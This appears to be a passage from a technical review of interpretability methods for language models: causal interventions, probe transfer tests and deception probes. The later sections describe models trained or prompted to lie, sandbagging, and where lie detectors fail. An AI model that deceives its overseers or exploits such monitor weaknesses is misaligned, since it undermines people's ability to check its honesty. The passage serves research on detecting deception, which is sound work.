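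The probe's output also changed during irrelevant turns. It correctly classified the "two failures" state 82% of the time right after a failed login, but only 10% of the time after five to eight irrelevant turns, when its output was usually "locked". One interpretation is that the model assigns the lock a higher probability as time passes. But the lock is permanent, whereas "two failures" ends at the next login attempt, so long quiet stretches are probably more common in locked sessions. A probe trained on such data could learn to predict "locked" from the length of the quiet stretch, a nuisance variable. Generating sessions with the same distribution of quiet turns in both states would separate these explanations.

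### Artificial inputs and small networks

The experiments in this section control different things, and each kind of control makes them less realistic. Mueller and colleagues used real pretrained models, but these had already learned whatever correlations exist in natural text, for example between sentiment and subject matter. The sentences generated from the grammar are also much less varied than ordinary writing. This lack of variety may matter less than expected for the autoencoders, since public ones trained on large amounts of natural text scored about as well as most of those trained on the generated sentences.

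With Othello or generated images, the researcher controls what the network learns from, but the network is small and its task is unusual. Nanda notes that Othello has far fewer possible states than language and a single correct solution, and that the model probably has more capacity than it needs, while language models always have less than they need. A network with spare capacity may be able to give each square a separate direction. A language model has to fit far more variables into its activations, and correlated ones may be the first to share a direction. The chess results show that linear board representations also form when the games are human rather than random, but chess too has only 64 squares and a fixed set of pieces, so the results don't address this concern.

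Generated text can also contain regularities that its designer didn't intend. In the login experiment, probes were most accurate at the model's fourth layer. A control with meaningless labels based only on the session's wording showed that probes on early layers could score well partly by memorising the sentence templates. The main results therefore came from layer 18, where accuracy was lower but the templates were less of a problem.

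## Interventions on the network's activations

In the login experiment, the model only read the sessions and never had to act on their state, so the results couldn't show whether it used the state. Researchers test whether a network uses a variable by changing the network's activations and checking whether its output changes. Examples include flipping discs in an Othello model's internal representation of the board and shifting the activations for false statements along a truth direction.

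An intervention can change a few directions at one layer and keep the rest of the activations as they were. Editing the input can't be this selective. For example, changing "Paris" to "Tokyo" in a prompt changes the country, the language, the continent and everything else the model knows about the city, at every layer. After an intervention, researchers check whether the model's answer changed, whereas after a text edit they usually check whether a probe's score changed. The more demanding intervention tests also specify the new answer in advance. If a direction holds the value of a variable, changing that value should produce the answer the new value implies and leave unrelated answers unchanged.

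### Giving Paris the country of Tokyo

Suppose someone claims that a certain subspace (the space spanned by a few directions) of a layer represents a city's country. An *interchange intervention* tests this claim in four steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city", and record the activations at the word "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on a base prompt, "Paris is in the country of", up to the same layer.
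3. At the word "Paris", replace the part of the activations that lies in the candidate subspace with Tokyo's, and keep everything else.
4. Let the later layers run as usual and read the next word.

If the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the new activations are

h = (I − QᵀQ)·h_Paris + QᵀQ·h_Tokyo.

The model should now answer "Japan". The same swap should not affect its other answers about Paris, so "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French", and "Paris is on the continent of" to "Europe". If the model answers "Japanese" to the language question, the subspace encodes the language as well as the country. Paris and Tokyo are a good pair because they differ in all three attributes. With Paris and Rome, the continent question would get the same answer whether or not the swap had changed the encoded continent.

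Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark on this procedure. It covers 3,552 cities with six attributes each, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. They define three scores for a feature that is supposed to represent attribute A:

- Cause = the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value of A when asked about A.
- Isolation = the share of swaps after which the model still gives the base's value when asked about another attribute, averaged over the other attributes.
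- Disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2.

For example, if swapping the "country" feature changes the country answer in 90% of cases, the language answer in 60% and the continent answer in 10%, the cause score is 90%. The language answer stays the same in 40% of cases and the continent answer in 90%, so the isolation score is the average of the two, 65%. The disentanglement score is the average of the cause and isolation scores, 77.5%.

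### Probes, autoencoders and distributed alignment search

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding such features in Llama2-7B. One was a probe that finds the subspace whose removal makes the attribute hardest to predict. Another was a sparse autoencoder, from which a linear classifier selected the relevant elements. A third, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), trains on the interventions themselves, adjusting Q by gradient descent so that swapping the subspace makes the model give the source's answer. The multi-task version of DAS also trains Q so that the swap leaves the other answers unchanged.

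| Method | Disentanglement, new entities | Disentanglement, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A swap that did nothing would have a disentanglement score of about 50%, because on prompts the model answers correctly, its cause score would be near 0% and its isolation score near 100%. The averages for the probe and the autoencoder are therefore not evidence that these methods separated the attributes, although they may have separated some of them. DAS scored higher, but it had the advantage of training on the kind of swap that the test uses.

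Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the city test in *MIB*, using newer models and three attributes. They balanced the questions so that half of the answers should change, which means that making no swap would again score about 50%. The table shows how often swaps at the best layer produced the expected answer, first for Gemma-2 2B and then for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
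|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85% / 83% | 67% / 64% | 70% / 70% |
| Selected units | 71% / 80% | 65% / 59% | 58% / 64% |
| Selected autoencoder elements | 72% / 72% | 56% / 57% | 59% / 57% |
| Whole activation vector | 62% / 62% | 57% / 53% | 56% / 57% |

This experiment used large public autoencoders, and their elements were on the whole no better than the network's own units. Poor reconstruction can't explain this result, because the experiment kept the part of the activations that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

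In *RAVEL*, multi-task DAS separated language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude, and the same pairs were hard for all five supervised methods. The model may store country and language together, or it may compute the language from the country. In the second case, changing even a perfect country feature would also change the language, for example from "French" to "Japanese", and the isolation score would penalise the feature for this. The score is based on the assumption that the model looks up each attribute separately, so a low score is as much evidence against that assumption as against the feature.

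How well a feature isolates one attribute also depends on the layer. Huang and colleagues' country feature had a fairly high cause score from layer 8 on, but its isolation score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16. Someone who measured only the cause score would have accepted the layer 8 feature, even though intervening on it changed other attributes about half the time.

### The source prompt decides what a swap can rule out

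Correlated variables can also mislead an intervention, because the source prompt supplies the new values of all variables at once. In the clearest example in *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues asked whether language models have a variable for the carry in addition. To add 17 and 75, for instance, people add the ones digits, get 12, write down the 2 and carry the 1.

Suppose the base prompt is 17 + 75, which has a carry and equals 92. Without the carry, the answer would be 82. If the subspace holds the carry, swapping in its value from any source prompt without a carry should produce 82. The table compares this prediction with those for two other variables the subspace might hold.

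| What the subspace holds | Answer with source 11 + 71 | Answer with source 30 + 47 |
|---|---|---|
| The carry | 82 | 82 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 82 | 72 |
| The whole answer | 82 | 77 |

The first source can't distinguish the three possibilities, because its carry differs from the base's but its own answer is the same as the one expected after the intervention. With sources of this kind, both DAS and whole-vector swaps seemed to find the carry in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B, but both failed completely with random sources. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the swaps had probably moved the tens digit of the answer, which is perfectly correlated with the carry in the first set of sources. A researcher who used only that set would have reported a carry variable for which there is little evidence.

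Their multiple-choice questions are an example of better source design. They hypothesised that a model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. If the source differs from the base in both the right option's position and the letters used as labels, the two variables predict different outputs, which makes the pair a conflict case for interventions. Swapping the position should produce the letter that the base prompt has at the source's position, while swapping the letter should produce the source's letter. At the best layer of Gemma-2 2B, swapping the position with DAS produced the expected answer 93% of the time, compared with 77% for swapping the whole vector.

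For the cities, they used two kinds of source: prompts that ask about an attribute, and Wikipedia sentences that mention a city without asking anything. The Wikipedia sentences reduce false positives, because a prompt that asks something contains a pending answer, which can match the expected answer by coincidence. Whole-vector swaps failed to isolate the country with either kind of source, and with Wikipedia sentences their accuracy was around 50% or lower at every layer. DAS did well at layers 18 and 19 with attribute prompts and less well with Wikipedia sentences, but the overall conclusion was the same for both.

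### Erasing a variable

Researchers can also remove a variable from the activations, rather than replace its value, and see what the model can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced one such method, *amnesic probing*, in 2021. They train a linear probe for a property, project the probe's direction out of the activations, and repeat with a new probe until no linear probe can recover the property. When they compared the model's behaviour with and without the erased directions, they found that how well a probe can read a property doesn't predict how much removing it harms the model's word predictions.

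Erasing a property is harder to interpret than swapping it because erasure has no single expected answer. Performance may drop because the model relied on the property, or because the projection damaged something else. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the erased subspace to reverse a property instead of removing it. In its example, "The skater the officers love [blank] happy", the verb should be "is" because its subject is "the skater". A model that wrongly placed the blank inside the relative clause "the officers love" would choose "are".

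They looked for the subspace that encodes whether a word is inside such a clause, using training sentences in which the same words occurred both inside and outside one. All the training verbs were in the past tense, which kept singular and plural verb forms out of the data. They then pushed the activations at the blank towards "inside" or "outside" and measured the probability of the wrong verb. The two pushes should have opposite effects, which general damage to the activations would not produce. As a further control, they also tried ten random subspaces. Every layer of the BERT models encoded the clause boundary, but it was only in the middle layers that the models used it as English grammar requires.

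The probe determines what an erasure removes. Kumar and colleagues' result matters here because a max-margin probe for service can lie on the diagonal between the service and food axes. Removing that diagonal moves a review at (1, 1), which praises both, to (0, 0), so information about both service and food disappears. A review at (1, −1), which praises only the service, doesn't move. The erasure therefore removes too much from reviews where the variables agree and nothing from the conflict cases. If the training data include a few conflict cases, a second probe can still recover service along the other diagonal. Removing that direction as well erases both variables completely. A model that needed only food would then fail, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had relied on service.

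To describe these two faults, Canby, Davies and colleagues (*How Reliable Are Causal Probing Interventions?*, 2025) call an intervention *complete* if it fully changes the target property and *selective* if it leaves other properties alone. Every method they compared showed a tradeoff between the two. Erasing directions shows why, since each additional direction removes more of the target but also more of everything else. Ravfogel and colleagues used 8 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Erasing all 768 would be perfectly complete but would tell us nothing about the target, because it would remove every other property too. In *RAVEL*, larger features likewise generally had higher cause scores and lower isolation scores.

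Erasure can be selective. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes one direction in Gemma4-12b and two in Qwen3-8B whose removal at one layer reduced accuracy on logical inference to about chance. Removing them left performance on general knowledge questions, working memory and multiplication mostly intact. Keeping only these directions at that layer preserved logical inference but impaired the other tasks.

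This rules out general damage, but none of those control tasks is closely correlated with logical validity. Plausibility is closely correlated with it, because people and models tend to accept arguments with plausible conclusions. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that adding a plausibility direction changed models' judgements of validity, and that adding a validity direction changed their judgements of plausibility. A direction can therefore control answers about validity without representing validity. Separating validity from plausibility would require testing the direction on valid arguments with implausible conclusions and invalid arguments with plausible ones.

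### Readable directions with little effect

Several experiments from 2026 found probe directions that predicted a variable well but hardly affected the model's behaviour. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes probes that detect which of three types of behaviour a model shows when errors propagate through its written reasoning. Adding the probe's direction to the activations, at many strengths and across 11,556 generated answers, changed the type no more often than adding a random direction. For one type, none of 726 attempts produced a change. Another type had too few examples to settle the question. Adding eight directions at once at very high strength changed 14 of 57 cases of the third type, so at least some of the failure came from using only one direction.

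In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on the language model Minerva-7B distinguished true from false premises with 0.77 accuracy. Removing the probe's direction from the activations changed the model's output in only 3 cases, the same number as removing the direction for an unrelated word. Interventions worked when they used directions from a different method, which takes into account how activations affect later layers. The first intervention therefore failed because of the direction the probe found, and its failure doesn't show that the model ignores the premise.

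*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-1B, removing the elements that mattered only to the probe changed none of the model's predictions, while removing those that mattered only to the output changed all of them. This contrast is less informative than it sounds, because the researchers had sorted the elements by their estimated influence on the output before testing that influence.

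Tiwari and colleagues found that few of the elements most aligned with the truth probe in Gemma-2-9B mattered to the model's answers. Removing the probe's whole direction, however, changed 18% of the answers, against less than 1% for random elements. The direction clearly affects the answers, but it is less clear whether the model uses it to represent truth. When they removed the 16 elements that mattered to both probe and model, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Much of this imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times out of 800, but the rates still differ, with 12% of "True" answers changing and 4% of "False" ones. The elements might hold evidence that a statement is true, or they might just make the model more inclined to answer "True". Swapping them between true and false statements would distinguish these possibilities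 better than removing them.

One reason for such failures is statistical, and it doesn't require the model to ignore the variable. Suppose one unit's activity is T plus noise, and a second unit carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, which gives T exactly. But the two classes differ only in the first unit. Adding the probe's direction to the activations raises the first unit and lowers the second, so half of the change goes to a unit that has nothing to do with T. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general formula. If Δμ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance of the activations within the classes, the best linear probe is

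w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

which points along Δμ only in special cases, for example when the noise is equal in all directions and uncorrelated. This may be why the class-average directions for truth usually had larger effects than those from logistic regression. A failed intervention along a probe's weights is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the variable. The researcher should at least try the difference of averages as well.

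Restricting the probe can also help. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes probes confined to directions that strongly affect later layers. Their median accuracy was lower than that of ordinary probes (90.4% versus 93.8%), but they were much better at changing the model's behaviour. Ordinary probes sometimes work too. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), researchers added a probe's direction for rightward motion to the activations of three video-generating models in cases where an object would have rolled left. The object then rolled right far more often than in the control condition.

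### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

A successful swap can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that swapping a subspace can change the output as predicted even though the network doesn't use that subspace to carry the variable. They called this an interpretability illusion. A network with three units is enough to produce one. Let x be the variable, either 1 or −1:

- Unit a equals x, but later layers ignore it.
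- Unit b is 0 on every input, but later layers would multiply it by 2.
- Unit c equals x, and later layers read it with a weight of 1.

The output is 2b + c, which always equals x, and only unit c carries the variable to the output. Suppose we swap the component along the direction halfway between a and b, with x = 1 in the base and x = −1 in the source. The base activations (a, b, c) are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (−1, 0, −1). The swap changes a and b by −1 each and gives (0, −1, 1), so the output is −2 + 1 = −1, the same as if we had swapped the true variable. This happens because the direction combines a, which varies with x but doesn't affect the output, with b, which affects the output but is 0 on every input.

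Splitting the direction exposes this, but testing on new inputs doesn't, because the swap works for any pair of values. Swapping a alone has no effect because later layers don't use it, and swapping b alone has no effect because it is 0 in both runs, whereas swapping c alone works.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition is too broad, because it also counts some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The three-unit network proves that a correct output is not enough, but we can't infer from it how often DAS finds such directions in practice. DAS is more exposed to this problem than a probe, because it searches for whatever direction produces the right output.

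Work on steering suggests that interventions often change a model's behaviour without acting on its representation of the intended concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared steering directions for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B with the sparse autoencoder elements for the same concepts. The directions trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most, but were nearly perpendicular to those elements. These directions may work through some other mechanism, or the autoencoder elements may describe the concepts poorly. The results in *RAVEL* and *MIB* make the second explanation quite plausible.

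The three-unit example also illustrates an older objection, that interventions create activations that no input would produce. Unit b is never −1 in normal operation, so the network's response to that value is weak evidence of what it normally does. Interchange interventions reduce this problem by taking values from a real input instead of adding noise or a large multiple of a direction. The problem remains, though, because realistic parts may still form an unrealistic combination. For example, no text describes a Paris that is in both Japan and Europe. If the model still answers each question as predicted, that is good evidence that it handles the attributes separately. If its answers are nonsense, the attributes may be entangled, or the unusual combination may have disrupted the later layers.

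Researchers can check for disruption by measuring how much an intervention changes the model's predictions on unrelated text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares directions only at strengths that change these predictions equally. The paper notes that the directions may still disrupt the task by different amounts.

All of these methods also assume something about the form of the representation. DAS looks for a linear subspace, so it can miss the carry variable if the network represents it nonlinearly. Allowing any nonlinear map doesn't solve this, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can align a network with almost any algorithm. Roughly, as long as different inputs produce different activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables itself and convert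 the result back into activations that lead to the right output.

In their experiment, such maps reached 100% accuracy on interchange interventions in language models with random weights. The task was to finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something to the other person. The right word is "Mary", but models with random weights can't work that out, so the score had come from the map. Restricting the map to be linear makes success informative because a linear map can't do this much computation, but it requires assuming that the network represents the variable linearly. Training the same kind of map in the same way on a network with random weights would show how much of a given score the map can produce alone.

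### Predicting mistakes on changed inputs

If an intervention has found a variable that the model really uses, that variable should also have uses beyond further interventions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used such variables to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would make mistakes on altered inputs.

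Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, takes the variable's value from a test prompt and inserts it into several other prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model is using its normal procedure on the test prompt, the inserted value should lead to the answer this procedure implies. If the results are inconsistent, the model's answer to the test prompt is probably wrong. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but someone must first find the procedure and locate its variables.

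The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers on two tasks. In the first, the model judges whether a price lies between two others, and the altered prompts use a different currency format. The second is the task with Mary and John, and the altered prompts use names from another language. The confidence score is based on the probabilities the model assigns to its own output.

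| Prompts | Confidence | Probe, last word of prompt | Probe, causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, ordinary | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Prices, altered | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Names, ordinary | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Names, altered | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The probes did better than counterfactual simulation on ordinary price questions, but they lost most of their advantage over guessing on altered ones. Across five tasks, counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 altered settings.

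Huang, Tao and colleagues conclude that causal features are more robust than others. The comparison between the two probes supports this, since the probe on the causal variable was more robust on both tasks. For prices, though, the difference between the probes was small, and most of the improvement came from the simulation. The price figures come from a version of the simulation that first extracts the model's yes-or-no answer. A simpler version, based on the probabilities of the first few output words, scored only 0.62 on the altered prices.

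The advantage also depends on how well researchers understand the task. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, they know little about the model's procedure beyond how it selects a lettered option. When the altered MMLU prompts contained distracting text, counterfactual simulation scored 0.81, against 0.77 for the confidence score. A swap can also work very reliably in an early layer and still predict mistakes poorly. Huang, Tao and colleagues suggest that the model computes some early variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right, so a variable can be causally important without having much to do with why the model fails.

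## What a passed or failed transfer test shows

Huang, Tao and colleagues' probe for wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.96 on ordinary price questions and 0.63 after they changed the currency format. A drop like this has at least three possible causes. The probe may have tracked a *proxy*, a nuisance variable that no longer matches the target on the new inputs. The network may represent the target along a different direction for those inputs. Or the new inputs may contain less information about the target, so that no probe could do well on them.

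An easy check is to train another probe on the new inputs. If it fails too, the information is probably missing or in a form that this kind of probe can't read. If it succeeds, the original probe missed information that the new one picked up, either because the original tracked a proxy or because the direction changed. A score far below chance from the original probe points to a proxy, as with the truth probes on negated sentences. However, the new probe may also have found a proxy, one that works only on the new inputs.

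### A truth probe that tracked the answer

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that lets a researcher tell these explanations apart. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meaning changes on every trial.

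Jayabahu trained probes for the secret bit only on ally trials, where the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. The same data would therefore train a probe for either, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. On rival trials the two are opposites, so a probe's AUROC for one is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

A version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals lied to them on every test trial. At its last layer, a probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. This failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth, because a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the secret bit, though perhaps only as a copy of the prompt. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival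 trials, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from separating the two variables.

The labels alone don't determine which variable such a probe picks up. Two other models trained on the same task gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. On their rival trials, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. This is consistent with a probe that reads the answer the model is about to give, because a constant answer carries no information about the bit and so can't invert the ranking. In the models that lied consistently, ally-trained probes were perfect at some earlier layers and inverted only at later ones, as expected if the answer forms in the later layers.

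### Floor, ceiling and headroom

To tell whether a low score is the network's fault, one needs to know how high any score could have been. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with two reference points. The *floor* is the best score reachable from a declared set of simple input properties, and the *ceiling* is the best score reachable from the full input. For a numerical target, the score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. If O stands for the simple properties and I for the full input, then

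floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

share recovered = (probe's R² − floor) / headroom.

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known, and E averages it over the inputs. If the activations depend only on the input, no probe can exceed the ceiling.

Garg tested this on small networks that combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate. The results differ because of sampling error, whose variance σᵢ² the network receives for each study, and because of real differences between the studies, whose variance τ² the network has to infer from the results. The best estimate weights each study by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), and the probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. Garg calculated the floor from the sampling variances alone and the ceiling from those variances and the results.

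| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe's R² | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Shifted | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on the shifted data, but the activations contained about the same share of the available information about τ² as before, so the fall doesn't show that the representation got worse. Sampling error made up a median of 71% of the variance in the shifted data, up from 31%. τ² is harder to estimate from noisier results, so the highest achievable score fell even further.

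Headroom can also vanish when the floor is high. If the target hardly depends on the hidden variable, the simple properties predict it nearly as well as the full input does. A high score then shows very little, as does a low score when the ceiling is low.

The network's own estimates got worse under the shift. The largest network's error was within 3% of an ideal estimator's on ordinary data but about twice the ideal on shifted data. The shift therefore damaged something that this probe doesn't measure, and a stable share of the headroom doesn't guarantee that the network works as well as before.

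The comparison is also useful between ordinary datasets. In scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, Garg's probes for a similar precision measure had an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probes recovered nearly the same share of the headroom between the floor and the ceiling, 57% and 52%. With real data like these, researchers have to estimate the ceiling by training a predictor on the full input. A predictor that is too weak makes the estimated ceiling too low and the share recovered too high.

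### Did the test set break the correlation?

A floor can also show whether a test set broke the correlation between the target and the simple properties. Garg trained and tested simple classifiers on the same data as several published probes. For text, the classifiers saw only short sequences of letters and words. For Othello, they saw who had placed each disc and when, but not which discs later changed colour.

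| Probe | Floor | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, from number comparisons to Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Truth, from cities and negated cities to negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Age, gender, education and status of a chatbot's user | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Othello, black, white or empty (linear) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello, mine, theirs or empty (linear) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
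| Coordinates of places worldwide (R²) | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |

The floors for truth show that Marks and Tegmark's transfer tests removed the wording cues in their training statements. Testing on the same kind of statement would have kept those cues, because the floor for "larger than" comparisons alone is 0.99. When Garg trained the simple classifier on "larger than" and tested it on "smaller than", its accuracy was 0.00, so every test item was a conflict case for wording. On this transfer, the published probe for the 13B model scored 0.07, about what a probe that tracks wording would score, and the probe for the 70B model scored 0.55.

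A floor at chance excludes only the variables that the simple classifier could have learned. Garg's classifiers were trained only on the training statements, so they had no information that Paris and France go together. A probe could therefore beat them by tracking close association or text probability, which both depend on what the language model learned in training. Adding each statement's log probability to the simple properties would give a stricter floor.

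The probes for user attributes did no better than word counts. Language models had written the conversations by playing users with a given attribute, so the text was full of cues. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested them on those by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 0.76–0.90, so some of the cues were specific to the style of the model that wrote the text. These results don't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a model of its user. Garg suggests using data in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute. Such data would be hard to design, because the chatbot can infer the attribute only from the wording, and removing every cue would also lower the best accuracy a probe could reach. The text would need cues that require knowledge to interpret, such as a user's memories of a historical event.

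In Othello, the linear probe for black and white scores below its floor, and only the linear probe for "mine" shows that the network works out the colour changes. The conclusion about the nonlinear colour probe, which scored 0.89, depends on the choice of floor. The probe recovered 72% of the headroom above a floor based only on the square and the move number, but 45% of the headroom above the disc-placement floor. Researchers should therefore choose the simple properties that set the floor before they see the probe's score.

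### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Deception probes are a hard case because their training data usually come from models that were told to lie, while people worry about models that lie without being told to.

Researchers usually train a deception probe by presenting the same factual statement as the model's own words after two different prompts, one to act honestly and one to act deceptively. The probe learns to tell which prompt preceded the statement. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 and reported AUROCs of 0.96 or more on strategic deception, such as concealing insider trading. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied it to Gemma 2 9B and got an average AUROC of only 0.689 over ten datasets. The probe scored 0.374 on one dataset, in which the model is pressured to contradict facts it has learned.

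Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each test dataset, and nine of the ten probes scored at least 0.993 on the rest of the same dataset. The classes were therefore almost perfectly separable from the activations. But a probe trained this way can use any difference between the classes in that dataset, including topic and phrasing, so the result doesn't establish that the activations contained a signal for deception. A text-only baseline for each dataset would help to determine whether they did.

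Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared spontaneous and instructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each system prompt contained a fact that the user would ask about. In the instructed version, the prompt also included an instruction to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous version, it included a motive to deceive but no instruction, and another language model judged whether the response was honest.

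| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98% | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93% | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89% | 0.918 |

Probes transfer better from spontaneous to instructed lies than the reverse. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that its noisier labels kept the probe from relying on peculiarities of the setting. Aliasing is a simpler explanation. In the instructed data, every lie follows an instruction to lie, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. The spontaneous data contain no such instruction, so a probe trained on them must use another feature that is still present when the model lies on request. Because the judge assessed responses by their content, the probe may detect that a response contradicts or omits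 a fact in the prompt, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

Probes that also had to tell fabrication from omission transferred much worse. After training on instructed data, they recognised 99.5% of honest spontaneous responses but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous data and tested on instructed data recognised 94% of honest responses, 100% of fabrications and 92% of omissions. Since the probes trained on instructed data almost never mislabelled an honest response, some of the loss may come from decision boundaries that don't fit the spontaneous data.

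Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on one of three kinds of lie (fabrications, omissions or exaggerations) or on a mixture of all three, then tested them on four other datasets. The best training set depended on the test dataset and the layer, and it was never the mixture.

On one of these datasets, where Mistral-Small-3.1-24B falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous, five types of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe trained on half of that dataset, using activations after a follow-up question, scored about 0.95 on the other half. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents such denials as the inverse of a direct fabrication. It seems at least as likely that the five types of probe had learned a proxy for honesty, such as whether the text sounds harmless. The lies in this dataset are harmless-sounding denials and the honest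 responses admit to dangerous knowledge, so a probe relying on that proxy would rank them in the wrong order.

### Choosing the directions that transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, suggest that a probe fails on new data because it uses the wrong directions, even when its training data would have supported better ones. They tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as follows:

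1. Record the activations for honest and deceptive responses in role-playing scenarios, and compute their *principal components*, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Keep the first 100.
2. Select a small set of these components.
3. Train a probe on the role-playing data, using only the selected components.
4. Test it on other datasets.

They compared two ways of selecting components. The first was a search for the components that most improved the score on labelled examples from the test dataset, with separate examples used for the final score. In the second, a language model read the role-playing texts at both ends of each component and rated how well the contrast between them would generalise. In the table, "sandbagging" means deliberately doing badly on a test.

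| Test dataset | All activations | Components chosen by language model | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap for insider trading and 25% for sandbagging, without any data from the test sets. A third dataset was uninformative because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on it.

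In every column, the role-playing data alone determined the probe's weights. The improvement therefore came from leaving directions out, as we would expect if the ordinary probe's score included nuisance variables. Keeping only the components with the largest weights didn't help, since these included the ones that failed to transfer.

The results are weaker evidence for one set of directions that works on every dataset. The search selected 13, 7 and 14 components for the three test datasets, and only five appeared in more than one selection. Random selections of the same sizes from 100 components would share three or four. Each dataset seems to need mostly its own directions. Natarajan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing the training prompts. Their best single probe averaged 0.721, and choosing a different probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. They chose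 the probes by test score, which inflates the 0.797, but the gain was large on the dataset with the score of 0.374, which rose to 0.697.

AUROC also ignores the threshold, which a working detector needs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers trained truth probes on plain statements and applied them to statements in a chat format. The probes still ranked true above false, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 in two models, but the scores had shifted by an offset, so the old threshold no longer applied. In one of the models, this held only at deeper layers. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), which used a fixed threshold, one type of probe flagged 53–97% of lies and at most 7% of honest responses in most of the larger models. In two smaller models, that type and another flagged 20–97% of honest responses.

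### The wording of the training prompts

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, factual statements, layers and token positions. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and none of the other three factors explained more than 3%. They conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements. But the two training classes differ only in the prompt, so the probes can only learn what the prompts change. That might be an intention, a role the model has adopted, or the wording.

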